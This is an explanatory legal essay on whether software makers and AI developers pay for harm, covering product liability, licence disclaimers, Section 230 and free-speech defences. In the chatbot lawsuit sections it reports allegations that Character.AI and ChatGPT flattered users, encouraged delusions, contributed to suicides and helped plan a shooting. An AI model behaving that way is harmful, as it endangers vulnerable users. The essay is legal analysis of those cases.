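Alexander (2021), writing on the same blog, reported that as of 2017 no published decision had found software to be a product under any state's product liability law. He was surprised by how few people had sued software makers over personal injuries. Bexis quotes a law professor who, in autumn 2022, still knew of no reported case in which a court had held a software manufacturer strictly liable for a defect. Someone forecasting in early 2023 had good reason to expect resistance, but the evidence was weaker than a long run of defendants'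 victories would have been, because there had been few lawsuits.

There was also one small sign of change in September 2022, when a Florida judge ruled in *Brookes v. Lyft* that the ride-hailing company's app was a product. A man hit by a Lyft driver had sued the company, arguing that the app was defective and had distracted the driver. The judge reasoned that the claim arose from a defect in the app, not from any ideas in it. Although the ruling was unpublished and came from a trial court, a federal judge in Florida relied on it less than three years later.

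### Judging one feature at a time

The more influential change came in a large federal case in California. Families, mostly parents suing on behalf of their children, alleged that social media companies had designed their platforms to be addictive. The companies asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to dismiss the product liability claims, arguing that a platform is a service.

She agreed in November 2023 that the platforms were not tangible, and she declined to follow the analogy with sales law. But she considered an "all or nothing" answer too simple, so she asked whether each feature that the families had called defective resembled a physical product or was closer to ideas and expression. According to Bexis, she compared parental controls to the locks on bottles and televisions, and limits on screen time to physical timers and alarms. The other four alleged defects, which concerned account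 deletion, photo filters, the labelling of edited images and the reporting of harmful material, also passed this test.

Bexis objects that no state's courts had used this test and that even the plaintiffs had not proposed it. A federal judge hearing claims under state law is supposed to apply that law, not develop a new version of it. He also argues that the test has no natural limit, since almost anything with a function resembles some physical device.

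That worry is fair, since none of the six features failed the test. But the test does exclude ideas and content, and Gonzalez Rogers treated the timing and content of the platforms' notifications as protected speech. The test is loose mainly when a judge has to decide whether a feature is close enough to a physical counterpart.

A California state court took a different view in October 2023, a month before her ruling. Hearing similar claims, it held that social media platforms were not products but allowed the negligence claims to go ahead. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) cites that ruling alongside the March 2026 jury verdict that found Meta and YouTube negligent. The plaintiff in that trial did not have to show that the platforms were products to win. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that California should extend product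 liability to platform features and describes the state's courts as still "at a crossroads".

Segura and Lanphear, two defence lawyers writing as guests on the Drug and Device Law blog, sort the recent decisions into three groups. Some judges follow Gonzalez Rogers and examine each feature, as a federal court did in 2024 with the safety features of Uber's app. Others ask whether the app as a whole resembles a physical product. Their example is a 2024 Florida case against the dating app Grindr, where the court emphasised that the company had designed, marketed and profited from the app. This example is weaker than it looks, because the decision was a recommendation that the district judge had not adopted when the parties ended the case. A third group of judges separates an app's design from its content.

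Nearly all of these rulings came on motions to dismiss, and Segura and Lanphear write that courts have yet to decide the question on a full factual record. In most of these cases, the judge has so far decided only that a victim may try to prove a defect. *Brookes* went a stage further because Lyft had asked for judgment before trial.

### What the judge decided in Garcia

The first prominent ruling on a chatbot came in May 2025, in a lawsuit Megan Garcia brought after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI versions of fictional figures and invented companions. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) quotes the company's argument that product liability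 "does not apply to a service like C.AI" or to intangible content.

Judge Anne Conway distinguished two kinds of allegation in Garcia's complaint. Some concerned what the characters had said, including sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Others concerned the app's design, which allegedly did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made the characters behave like people. Conway reasoned that Sewell could have had the harmful conversations only because of the alleged design defects. She held that Character.AI was a product where Garcia was complaining about faults in the app itself, but not where she was complaining about the "ideas or expressions" inside it.

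Commentators read this sentence differently. The legal news service Mealey's reported in *Judge* (2025) that a chatbot "constitutes a product under Florida law". Lawyers at Arnold & Porter, a firm that often represents defendants, read it much more narrowly, writing in Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* that the question "remained open" after the ruling. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* takes a position between these two, calling the decision an indication of "a possible shift". Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, describes the decision as extending the feature-focused reasoning in the social media litigation.

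Conway decided that Character.AI was a product for some purposes, but she did not hold that every chatbot is a product, and her wording leaves out claims based on what a chatbot tells its users. She ruled on the pleadings, without evidence about how the app worked. In July 2025 she refused to let the defendants appeal early, and on 7 January 2026 the parties announced a settlement. No appeals court reviewed her reasoning, and no jury decided whether the app was defective.

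Two other parts of the ruling could matter as much to AI developers. Conway found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, because the company had released an app that created a foreseeable risk it could control. This supported the negligence claim whether or not the app was a product. She also allowed Garcia to pursue Google as a component maker, based on allegations that it had contributed the underlying technology and substantially participated in building it into the app. Under that theory, a frontier developer could be liable for a defective app that another company built on its model. Garcia would still have had to prove what Google had supplied.

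The line between design and content is hard to apply to the kind of misuse that worries AI researchers most. If someone uses a model to write a computer worm, the harm comes from the text that the model produced. The developer would rely on *Winter* and call that text information, like the mushroom book. The victims would reply that working code does a job, as Jeppesen's charts did, and that the defect lay in a design that let the model write it. None of these cases required a court to choose between those two descriptions. Developers can most easily foresee product claims over features such as age checks and parental controls, so they have more reason to test those features than to check what their models can help criminals do.

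### The ChatGPT cases

OpenAI now faces the same question in a much larger group of lawsuits. Families and users have sued it in several California courts, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged delusions or contributed to deaths. Seven plaintiffs or families petitioned to have the cases heard together. They called ChatGPT a product and alleged that OpenAI had released it "without reasonable safety testing and guardrails". They blamed features such as its long-term memory, tendency to agree with users and human-like manner.

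On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). His order covered twelve cases, and he recommended that they be heard in San Francisco. OpenAI supported the petition. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, opposed it, as did a bank that had brought another of the cases. Murphy also halted further challenges to the pleadings until the cases had a trial judge.

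Murphy's order dealt with where and how the courts would hear the cases, and he did not decide whether ChatGPT was a product. McWaters and Stubblefield therefore put too much weight on the official title when they treat its reference to product liability as a further sign that courts are willing to accept the plaintiffs' theory.

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product. Its filings in the coordinated cases call it a "software based service", according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), which predicts that the point will be "dispositive" if a court agrees. Such a ruling would certainly damage the strict liability claims, but the October 2023 ruling on social media shows that a California court can reject the product label and still let a negligence claim proceed. The article also predicts that lawyers will fight hardest over access to companies' internal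 safety evaluations and records of attempts to make their models misbehave, which plaintiffs can also seek through a negligence claim.

In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause or dismiss a federal lawsuit over a man who killed his mother and then himself after using ChatGPT. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he refused because the state cases would not resolve all the claims. His ruling addressed which courts should hear the dispute and left open whether ChatGPT is a product. In May Google asked a federal court in San Jose to dismiss a father's lawsuit over his son's suicide. The company argued that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are unsuitable for product liability claims, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

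That argument has some force. Every copy of a hiking map shows the same path, but a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so it is harder to identify the defect or an alternative design that would have prevented the injury. The argument is weaker against claims about features that work the same way for everyone, such as a missing age check.

The most recent dispute is in Florida, where victims' families and survivors have sued OpenAI over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Rinkerman describes one family's complaint, which alleges that ChatGPT helped the accused gunman plan the attack. The family claims strict liability for defective design and missing warnings, negligence, and negligent entrustment, which usually means giving something dangerous to a person who should not have it. To argue that ChatGPT is a product, their lawyers cite OpenAI's own descriptions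 of it as one.

In October 2026 OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss three of these suits. It argued that ChatGPT cannot be a product at all, much less a defective one, and that a chatbot is not liable when criminals use factual information (Field 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their complaints, and OpenAI moved to dismiss them again in November (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). Conway's reasoning might help the plaintiffs because she also applied Florida law, but another federal judge does not have to follow it. Their claims also depend heavily on what ChatGPT told the gunman, and Conway left what a chatbot says outside product liability.

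## Why do licence terms that refuse responsibility hold up in court?

The plumbing firm that lost a month of invoices could still sue for breach of contract, because the economic loss rule blocks only tort claims. But the software company usually writes the contract. If the accounting program cost $400 and the missing invoices came to $30,000, a typical licence would let the firm recover at most $400.

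A firm that buys software would have more legal protection if the licence had no terms refusing responsibility. Courts mostly treat software as goods, so the sales chapter of the Uniform Commercial Code applies, and its default rules favour buyers. A business that sells goods makes an implied warranty of merchantability, a promise that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, even if nobody discussed quality. If they are not, the buyer can claim for the defect itself and for consequential losses that the seller had reason to foresee, such as uncollected invoices.

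But section 2-316 of the Code also lets sellers disclaim the implied warranties, as long as a written disclaimer of merchantability uses that word and is conspicuous, which is why licences often put it in capital letters. Section 2-719 lets sellers cap damages at the price and exclude consequential losses, unless the exclusion is unconscionable, meaning so unfair that a court will not enforce it. Many licences also require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and few people would do that alone to recover $400.

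A cap limits how much a company can owe for a bug in its software. If the same fault hit 1,000 plumbing firms, they would lose $30 million in total and the company would owe at most $400,000. The company would still worry about refunds and its reputation, but the threat of lawsuits would give it little reason to spend more on testing.

Some lawyers had expected the Code to protect software buyers. The New Republic's *We Need Strict Laws If We Want More Secure Software* quotes a commentator who predicted in 1985 that the Code "will not serve as a vehicle for manufacturers to limit their liability". The article concludes that it became such a vehicle in the mid-1990s.

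### Terms inside the box

Buyers used to have a good objection to these terms, because they had paid before seeing them. In *Step-Saver v. Wyse* (1991) a federal appeals court refused to enforce a disclaimer on a software package. The buyer had ordered by telephone, and the seller had not mentioned any disclaimer when it promised to ship the goods.

The Seventh Circuit's *ProCD, Incorporated, v. Zeidenberg* (1996) made it much harder to challenge a licence on the ground that the buyer couldn't read its terms before paying. ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling a database from over 3,000 telephone directories. It sold the discs to the public for about $150 and charged businesses more. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the cheaper version from a shop in Wisconsin and resold the listings online, although the licence allowed only non-commercial use. The box had a notice about the licence, but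 the terms were inside.

Judge Frank Easterbrook held that those terms bound Zeidenberg. A seller can decide what counts as accepting its offer, and ProCD had asked buyers to accept by using the program after they had a chance to read the licence. Zeidenberg could have returned the discs for a refund. Easterbrook compared the purchase to buying insurance, an airline ticket or a radio, where the customer also pays before receiving the detailed terms. He wrote that competition between sellers, not intervention by judges, protects consumers from bad terms.

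Nobody in the case claimed that ProCD's software was faulty. But Easterbrook thought that refusing to enforce terms that buyers saw only after paying would also make software sellers owe consequential damages for every shortfall in performance, which "would drive prices through the ceiling". Companies that wanted to enforce disclaimers could use the same reasoning.

### The hospital bid

Four years later, the Supreme Court of Washington used that reasoning to decide a case about a serious bug, *MA Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corporation* (2000). Mortenson, a construction company, had used Timberline's bidding software since at least 1990. In July 1993 it ordered eight copies of a newer version through a local dealer. Its purchase order listed the price and some support services but did not mention limits on liability. The licence, which was on the disc pouches and inside the cover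 of the manuals, capped Timberline's liability at the fee Mortenson had paid, whether the claim was for breach of warranty, negligence or strict liability.

That December, Mortenson used the program to prepare a bid for a hospital project in Seattle. An error message appeared 19 times in one day. Mortenson submitted the bid anyway, won the contract and then found that the bid was about $1.95 million too low. ENR's *Liability Disclaimers Lead Way As Digital Age Issues Weigh In* puts the bid at $70 million, so the error was just under 3 percent.

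After Mortenson sued for breach of warranty, an internal Timberline memo emerged. It was dated 26 May 1993, before Mortenson placed its order, and described a bug that appeared when four conditions coincided. The memo's author did not think the bug was a major problem. Other customers had apparently run into it, and Timberline had sent some of them a newer version. Timberline's lead programmer later accepted that recreating the four conditions could reproduce Mortenson's error message.

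Mortenson's staff said they had never seen the licence, because the dealer had opened the packages and installed the program. The judges assumed this was true and still ruled against the company. They adopted the approach of *ProCD* and held that Mortenson had accepted the licence by using the software, whether or not its staff had read it. They also relied on the companies' earlier dealings and on undisputed evidence that such licences were standard across the industry.

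Mortenson then argued that the cap was unconscionable because Timberline had known about the bug and had not disclosed it. The court replied that it had to judge the clause's fairness as of when the contract was made. It held that a hidden defect discovered later could not make an ordinary clause unfair, especially with "an innovative product such as software". It added that Mortenson was an experienced national contractor, not a retail customer.

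This is the weakest part of the opinion. The judges cited an earlier decision that had relied on the Code's official comment that these exclusions allocate "unknown or undeterminable risks". Mortenson did not know about the bug, but Timberline had described it in writing two months before the sale. The ruling therefore protected a company that knew of a fault and did not tell a new customer. The tester's warning did not increase Timberline's liability, and acting on it would have saved the company no more than the licence fee in damages.

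Justice Richard Sanders dissented. He thought the companies had made their contract when the dealer signed the purchase order, so the licence was a later proposal that bound Mortenson only if it agreed. He cited *Step-Saver* and a 1993 Arizona decision in which the judge observed that a seller could protect itself by not shipping until the buyer had accepted the essential terms. Sanders would have sent the case back to decide whether Mortenson had agreed. Mortenson might still have lost, because it had used the same company's licensed software for years.

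### Why the same terms failed for cars

Carmakers had also tried to disclaim responsibility by contract. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), Helen Henningsen was driving a new Plymouth when the steering failed and the car hit a wall. The printed warranty promised to replace defective parts for 90 days or 4,000 miles and disclaimed everything else. New Jersey's highest court held the disclaimer void. Four years later, in *Vandermark v. Ford*, a driver lost control of a nearly new Ford whose brakes had failed. The dealer relied on limits in its contract, but Justice Traynor wrote that they were immaterial because the dealer was strictly liable in tort.

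Most of the contrast arises because the drivers were injured whereas Mortenson lost money, a distinction Traynor drew in Seely's case.

The New Jersey judges also objected that nearly all American carmakers used the same warranty, so a buyer who disliked it could not get different terms from another maker. In *Mortenson*, by contrast, the court treated the uniformity of software licences as evidence of normal trade practice, which helped the seller.

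### What the licences and the cases show

Software sellers have used this freedom widely. In *What's in a Standard Form Contract?*, Marotta-Wurgler (2007) compared 647 software licences with the rules that apply when a contract is silent. Almost all the licences favoured the seller on balance. Larger companies offered more one-sided terms, and so did younger ones once she allowed for size. Businesses and consumers received similar terms, although the court in *Mortenson* had relied partly on the buyer's commercial experience.

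A companion study, *Competition and the Quality of Standard Form Contracts*, used a sample of the same size to test whether dominant companies impose worse terms. It found little evidence that they do, since companies with high and low market shares offered similar terms. This partly supports Easterbrook, because powerful sellers were not using the small print to exploit their position. But he also expected competition to improve terms, and companies that faced more of it did not offer better ones.

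One likely reason is that almost nobody reads these terms. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, found that only one or two in every 1,000 people shopping for software online opened the licence, and that most of those read only a small part. A seller would therefore win few customers by offering a more generous warranty in its licence. Sellers advertise quality where people will see it. Hillman and Barakat, in *Warranties and Disclaimers in the Electronic Age*, report that virtually all the sellers they sampled made promises on their websites and then disclaimed them in the licence.

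Scott (2008), in *Tort Liability for Vendors of Insecure Software*, reviewed the case law and found that courts used the Code to limit or bar the customer's recovery in the vast majority of reported decisions. In a 1991 case, an office supply company sought more than $2 million, claiming that defective software had driven it into bankruptcy. It recovered nothing because of the disclaimers in its contract.

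Scott also reports that no published decision had unequivocally found that a software vendor breached an express warranty. Vendors praise their products in general terms but avoid specific promises, and courts do not expect software to work perfectly. Even the implied warranty can be hard to enforce. The New Republic describes a 1986 case about a computer that was sold as Apple-compatible but failed to run Apple software. The court found no breach because it could not determine how incompatible the machine was when thousands of Apple programs were on sale.

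Published decisions are an imperfect sample of disputes, because a vendor whose product plainly does not work may refund a large customer to avoid a lawsuit. But that refund is roughly what the licence's liability cap would have allowed anyway.

### Where the terms stop working

Scott lists several ways around a disclaimer or a liability cap. Courts may refuse to let a general disclaimer cancel a specific promise in the same contract. They may set aside a limited remedy that has failed in practice, as an appeals court did in 1980 when a computer company promised repairs that never fixed the system. Fraud can also defeat a cap. Courts can reject clauses that are too harsh. In 1998 a New York court rejected an arbitration clause in a computer maker's terms that required customers to pay $4,000 in advance, half of it non-refundable.

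The Code treats injuries differently from financial losses. Under section 2-719, courts presume that a term excluding damages for personal injury from consumer goods is unconscionable, or unfair, unless the seller shows otherwise. If strict liability applies to an injury, as it might with the hiking app, the licence is no defence.

A liability cap may also fail to protect a company that was extremely careless. In 1992 New York's highest court ruled that a fire alarm company could not rely on its contract if it had been grossly negligent in ignoring signals from a Manhattan skyscraper. Other states have their own rules, but this possible exception is one reason Delta's surviving claim against CrowdStrike matters.

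Finally, a licence generally binds only the people who accept it. Easterbrook noted in *ProCD* that someone who found the discs in the street would not be subject to the licence. The victims of the MOVEit theft and of the AI-built worm would not be bound by the software's licence either.

### The terms for ChatGPT and Claude

AI developers adopted the standard software terms. OpenAI's terms of use for individuals, effective December 2024, provided ChatGPT "as is" and excluded consequential damages. They capped OpenAI's liability at the greater of $100 and what the user had paid in the previous twelve months, so a subscriber paying $20 a month could recover at most $240. American users also agreed to arbitration and gave up class actions, unless they opted out of arbitration within 30 days. Anthropic's 2024 consumer terms had a similar cap but counted only six months of payments, or $120 for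 a $20 monthly subscription.

OpenAI's terms also required businesses to indemnify it, which means covering its costs if someone else sues over their use of the service. An indemnity does not stop an injured third party from suing OpenAI, but it lets OpenAI seek its costs from the customer. OpenAI may recover very little if that customer is a small firm without much money or insurance.

Both companies have accepted one large risk. Since 2023 or 2024 they have promised to defend paying business customers, but not individual subscribers, against claims that a model's output infringes copyright. Large companies were reluctant to use AI-generated text and code without that protection, and they had the bargaining power to get it.

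## What did Section 230 protect, and does it cover AI output?

A licence protects a software company only against people who accepted it. Section 230 also applies to claims by people who never accepted a licence, but it protects only online services, and only from claims over information that somebody else supplied. It does not protect a company sued over its own code. CrowdStrike wrote its faulty update itself, so it could not attribute the content to a third party. The maker of the plumbing firm's accounting program would be in the same position.

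Section 230 therefore explains very little about why makers of office, accounting and security programs have rarely paid for bugs, but much more about why social media companies for years avoided defending their design decisions in court. OpenAI has now claimed the same protection for ChatGPT.

### Protection for other people's words

Before 1996, an online service could weaken its legal position by moderating its message boards. In 1995 a New York judge ruled that the online service Prodigy was legally the publisher of an anonymous attack on a brokerage firm, partly because Prodigy screened its users' posts. A service that screened nothing had a better defence. The Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), repeating an earlier opinion, calls this "a perverse incentive not to moderate". A company that avoids testing its product for fear of creating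 evidence against itself is responding to a similar incentive.

Congress responded with Section 230. Under its main provision, nobody who runs an online service may be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider". According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's note on a recent ruling, *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*, a defendant must show that it provides or uses an online service, that the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the information at issue, and that somebody else supplied that information. Courts look at the substance of a claim, so a plaintiff cannot avoid the statute by calling a complaint about users' posts "negligence".

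Social media cases usually depend on whether the claim treats the company as a publisher. The Ninth Circuit decides this by looking at the duty the company allegedly violated. If that duty would require the company to monitor what its users post, Section 230 bars the claim.

Section 230 has exceptions, including federal criminal law and intellectual property, so it has no bearing on the copyright suits against AI developers. It also separately protects companies that block material they consider objectionable. In 2009 the Ninth Circuit applied that clause to Kaspersky, a security company sued by the maker of a program its software had blocked. That dispute, too, was over how Kaspersky had treated another company's program.

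### From AOL to TikTok

Courts at first read the statute very broadly. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, somebody posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts with jokes about the attack and listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number as the contact. Zeran, who had nothing to do with them, received death threats and at one point an abusive call about every two minutes. He sued AOL for taking too long to remove the advertisements. In *Zeran v. AOL* (1997) a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred the claim even though he had told AOL about the posts. The judges feared that making services liable for posts they knew about would lead them to delete anything that drew a complaint and discourage them from looking for harmful posts, since they would then be liable for whatever they found.

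More than twenty years later, Matthew Herrick tried to avoid that result by suing over a product's design. His former boyfriend had created fake profiles of him on the dating app Grindr, and by Herrick's account more than a thousand men came to his home and workplace expecting sex. Herrick argued that the app Grindr sold was defective because it lacked adequate means of detecting such abuse. In *Herrick v. Grindr* (2019), another appeals court upheld the dismissal, reasoning that the harm came from the profiles, which his former boyfriend had written.

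*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) allowed plaintiffs to avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design. Snapchat had a filter that let users display their speed on a photo or video. Three young men died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their car left the road at about 113 miles an hour, and one of them had opened the filter shortly before the crash. Two of the families sued Snap for negligent design, alleging that the filter encouraged speeding because many users believed the app would reward them for reaching 100 miles an hour. The Ninth Circuit let the claim proceed because Snap had built the filter itself and could have removed it without monitoring or altering anything its users posted. Snap removed the filter the month after the ruling.

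The hardest cases concern recommendations, where a company chooses which of its users' posts to show to whom. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Facebook even when its algorithms suggested Hamas material, because deciding where to place other people's content is part of publishing. But in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), brought after ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died trying a choking "challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her, the Third Circuit held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect it.

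Courts still disagree about whether Section 230 protects platforms from claims about their design. Moody's, which analyses risk for insurers, contrasts two state court rulings. A New York appeals court applied Section 230 to claims that social media companies had helped to radicalise the man who killed Black shoppers at a Buffalo supermarket in 2022, although the plaintiffs had described the algorithms as defective products. A North Carolina court refused to apply it to the state's claim that TikTok had designed its app to addict children.

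### What early dismissal kept out of evidence

Zeran and Herrick both lost before trial, based on their complaints, so the courts never had to determine how Grindr looked for fake profiles, whether it had tried anything better, or what its engineers knew. CNN's *Google, Meta, Snap and TikTok must face teen addiction claims* (2023) describes Section 230 as a common way for websites to stop lawsuits over moderation before they develop.

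A company that expects this outcome has less reason to test its design for danger, because it will rarely have to explain the results. Section 230 covered only claims about users' content, but the limits of that category were unclear enough that few plaintiffs' lawyers would have spent years on a case they might lose in the first few months.

That changed in the large federal case before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. In November 2023 she ruled that Section 230 barred some of the families' claims but let others go ahead, including those about parental controls and age checks, and the companies then had to hand over internal records. According to the Daily Journal's *Judge rejects Meta's bid to shield moderation claims under Section 230*, Meta later tried to keep a group of state attorneys general from using its internal studies of its platforms' risks as evidence. Gonzalez Rogers ruled that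 the studies were relevant to whether Meta had misled the public, but let it object more narrowly to examples that might unfairly prejudice a jury. She also let the states call former employees as witnesses.

Meta and TikTok appealed her Section 230 rulings before trial. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit refused to hear the appeals, because Section 230 is a defence to liability and does not give companies a right to avoid trial. Companies can still ask a judge to dismiss a case under Section 230. But in the federal courts of California and eight other western states, a company that loses that motion will normally have to produce its records, and perhaps go through a trial, before an appeals court reviews the ruling.

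State courts can set their own rules on whether to allow an immediate appeal in this situation. Massachusetts's highest court does allow one, as its opinion in Meta's *Appendix to Extension Application* (2026) explains. It heard Meta's appeal and decided that Section 230 did not bar the state's claims that Meta had used unfair and deceptive practices.

### The Los Angeles verdict

The first social media addiction case to reach a jury was tried in a California state court. The plaintiff, whom the court called K.G.M., was 20 and said that she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay and "infinite scroll", a feed that never ends, to avoid relying on other users' posts. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial (AP, 2026).

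In March 2026, after a five-week trial, the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming her. Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta responded that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". YouTube's lawyers had argued that YouTube was not a social media platform.

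Meta and Google asked Judge Carolyn Kuhl to set the verdict aside or order a new trial, relying mainly on Section 230 and the First Amendment. She refused on 9 June. According to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, Kuhl found in a 26-page ruling that there was substantial evidence that Meta's design had harmed K.G.M. regardless of what content she viewed, and made a similar finding about YouTube. Kuhl had repeatedly told the jurors not to base liability on anything that Section 230 protected. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Christina Arlington Smith vs TikTok Inc* (2025), an order from the previous November, she had already remarked that Meta was repeating earlier arguments about Section 230.

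Meta and YouTube filed notices of appeal in July. The appeal is a real threat to the verdict, because the line between design and content is much less clear for an endless feed than for Snap's speed filter. The filter was dangerous whatever the user was filming, but an endless feed would not have kept K.G.M. watching if the videos had bored her. Two judges have also treated endless feeds differently in cases against the same companies. Gonzalez Rogers held in 2023 that Section 230 barred the federal plaintiffs' complaint about them. Kuhl wrote in a pretrial ruling on the First Amendment, quoted by LexBlog, that endless scroll "cannot be analogized to how a publisher chooses to make a compilation".

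A $6 million award is small for Meta and Google, but Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case* counts more than 3,300 similar cases in California's state courts and another 2,400 in federal court. If every plaintiff in the state cases received the same award, the total would be about $20 billion. Many will receive less or nothing, because each must prove what caused her injury even if Section 230 does not bar her claim. A defence lawyer's article on Mondaq cites a federal judge in New York who dismissed addiction claims against the gambling company DraftKings in December 2025. Those claims also concerned the product's design, but the judge held that New York's product liability law requires a physical injury.

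### Who writes a chatbot's answer?

For AI developers, the difficult part of the test is whether someone else supplied the information. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information. A company that runs an online service can therefore also be a provider of some of its content, and Section 230 does not protect it for material it helped create.

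Two older Ninth Circuit cases suggest how much a website can contribute to its users' content before it loses Section 230 protection. In *Carafano v. Metrosplash* (2003), someone had made a fake dating profile of an actress by filling in a website's questionnaire. The court protected the website because the user had chosen all the answers. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a website for people seeking flatmates required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children. The court held that Section 230 did not protect the website for the resulting profiles, which allegedly broke housing discrimination law, because it had helped to develop them. The website was still protected for an open box where users could write whatever they liked.

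A chatbot contributes much more to the content than Roommates.com did. The user types a question, and the model composes an answer that nobody else has written, in a style its developer trained it to use. *Anderson* further weakens the developer's position in courts that follow it, because writing a paragraph is more clearly a company's own act than selecting a video. During argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in February 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 might not cover AI-generated text. Three months later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared to distance AI companies from the statute when a senator asked about it. Neither remark binds a court, but both were available to forecasters by mid-2023.

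Developers can argue that Section 230 protects a model's answers because the model learned from text that many other people wrote, so its answers rearrange third-party information much as a search engine does. A commentary published on Mondaq finds this argument hard to sustain when the model produces new text that does not reproduce any particular source. The argument is stronger when a chatbot searches the web and quotes a page word for word, because the page's author is clearly another provider. It is weaker if the chatbot paraphrases the page and introduces the mistake that hurts somebody. *The Pipe, Not The Posts*, also on Mondaq, draws a similar line for social media platforms, which may be protected when they use generative AI to moderate users' posts but may not be when they use it to revise them.

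Developers can also point to the user's instructions. A criminal who asks a model for a computer worm has specified what he wants, as the person who filled in the dating questionnaire did. But he asked because he could not, or did not want to, write the code himself. If the model wrote the working parts, its developer would struggle to deny that it was responsible "in part" for the code.

Moody's observed in 2025 that AI companies had generally not raised Section 230 as a defence, probably because their systems contribute so much to the content. OpenAI raised it that November in its answer to the lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents. *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, a news report on the filing, says that the company also blamed Raine's misuse of ChatGPT and cited the liability limits in its terms of use. Neither Judge Conway's ruling in Megan Garcia's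 case nor the order that brought the ChatGPT lawsuits together decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answers.

### The free speech defence

AI companies have relied more heavily on the First Amendment, which limits the power of American governments and courts to penalise speech, than on Section 230. Character Technologies and Google made it their main ground for asking Judge Conway to dismiss Garcia's case. Harrison Dupré's *Judge Slaps Down Attempt to Throw Out Lawsuit* quotes her as saying that the companies had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She declined to accept the defence at that early stage, and the case settled before she had to return to it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) therefore slightly overstates the ruling when it says that she rejected the defence.

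Critics of AI developers say that a model predicts one word after another and does not intend to communicate anything. Defenders reply that people read its output for information and ideas, as they would a human author's text. The free speech defence is probably strongest when a chatbot has given someone accurate facts that are also in library books, which is how OpenAI describes ChatGPT's part in the Florida State University shooting. A widow suing over that attack has told the court that the First Amendment does not excuse OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The defence is weaker against a claim about a missing age check, because a company can check its users' ages without changing what the chatbot tells adults.

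The two defences also conflict, because a company that calls a chatbot's answer its own speech weakens its argument under Section 230 that somebody else supplied it. Lawyers can plead both in the alternative, and a company may still lose both. Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts: Part Deux* describes two social media rulings from August 2026. On the 5th, a federal judge in California refused to block a state law restricting algorithmic feeds for minors, reasoning that the feeds mostly reflected users' interests and were not the platforms' speech. On the 6th, a New Mexico judge found that Section 230 did not protect Meta's algorithms and product design.

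If neither defence ends the Raine case early, the court may have to examine how OpenAI tested GPT-4o, the model Raine used, before releasing it. OpenAI maintains in its filing that the model passed thorough mental health testing, while the family's lawyer says the company rushed it to market without full testing.

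## When have software makers been made to pay?

Most companies that have avoided paying for bad code sold standalone software. When code runs a machine that injures someone, the usual defences rarely help. The economic loss rule does not bar injury claims, a heart monitor is plainly a product, a patient has not accepted the manufacturer's licence, and Section 230 does not protect a company's own code. Manufacturers have paid in several such cases, and juries have sometimes added punitive damages to punish the defendant.

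### Two faults the manufacturers knew about

The lawsuits over the best-known software accidents ended in private settlements, so no jury decided whether the code was defective. The accidents involved the Therac-25, a machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, a state-owned company, built to treat cancer with electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients in the United States and Canada massive overdoses, and several died. At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, an operator entered the wrong type of beam and corrected it within a few seconds. The software registered only part of the correction, so the machine fired a beam strong enough to produce X-rays, without the metal target that should have been in its path. The patient received roughly a hundred times the intended dose. The previous model had the same bug, but separate hardware cut off the beam. The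 company left that hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software.

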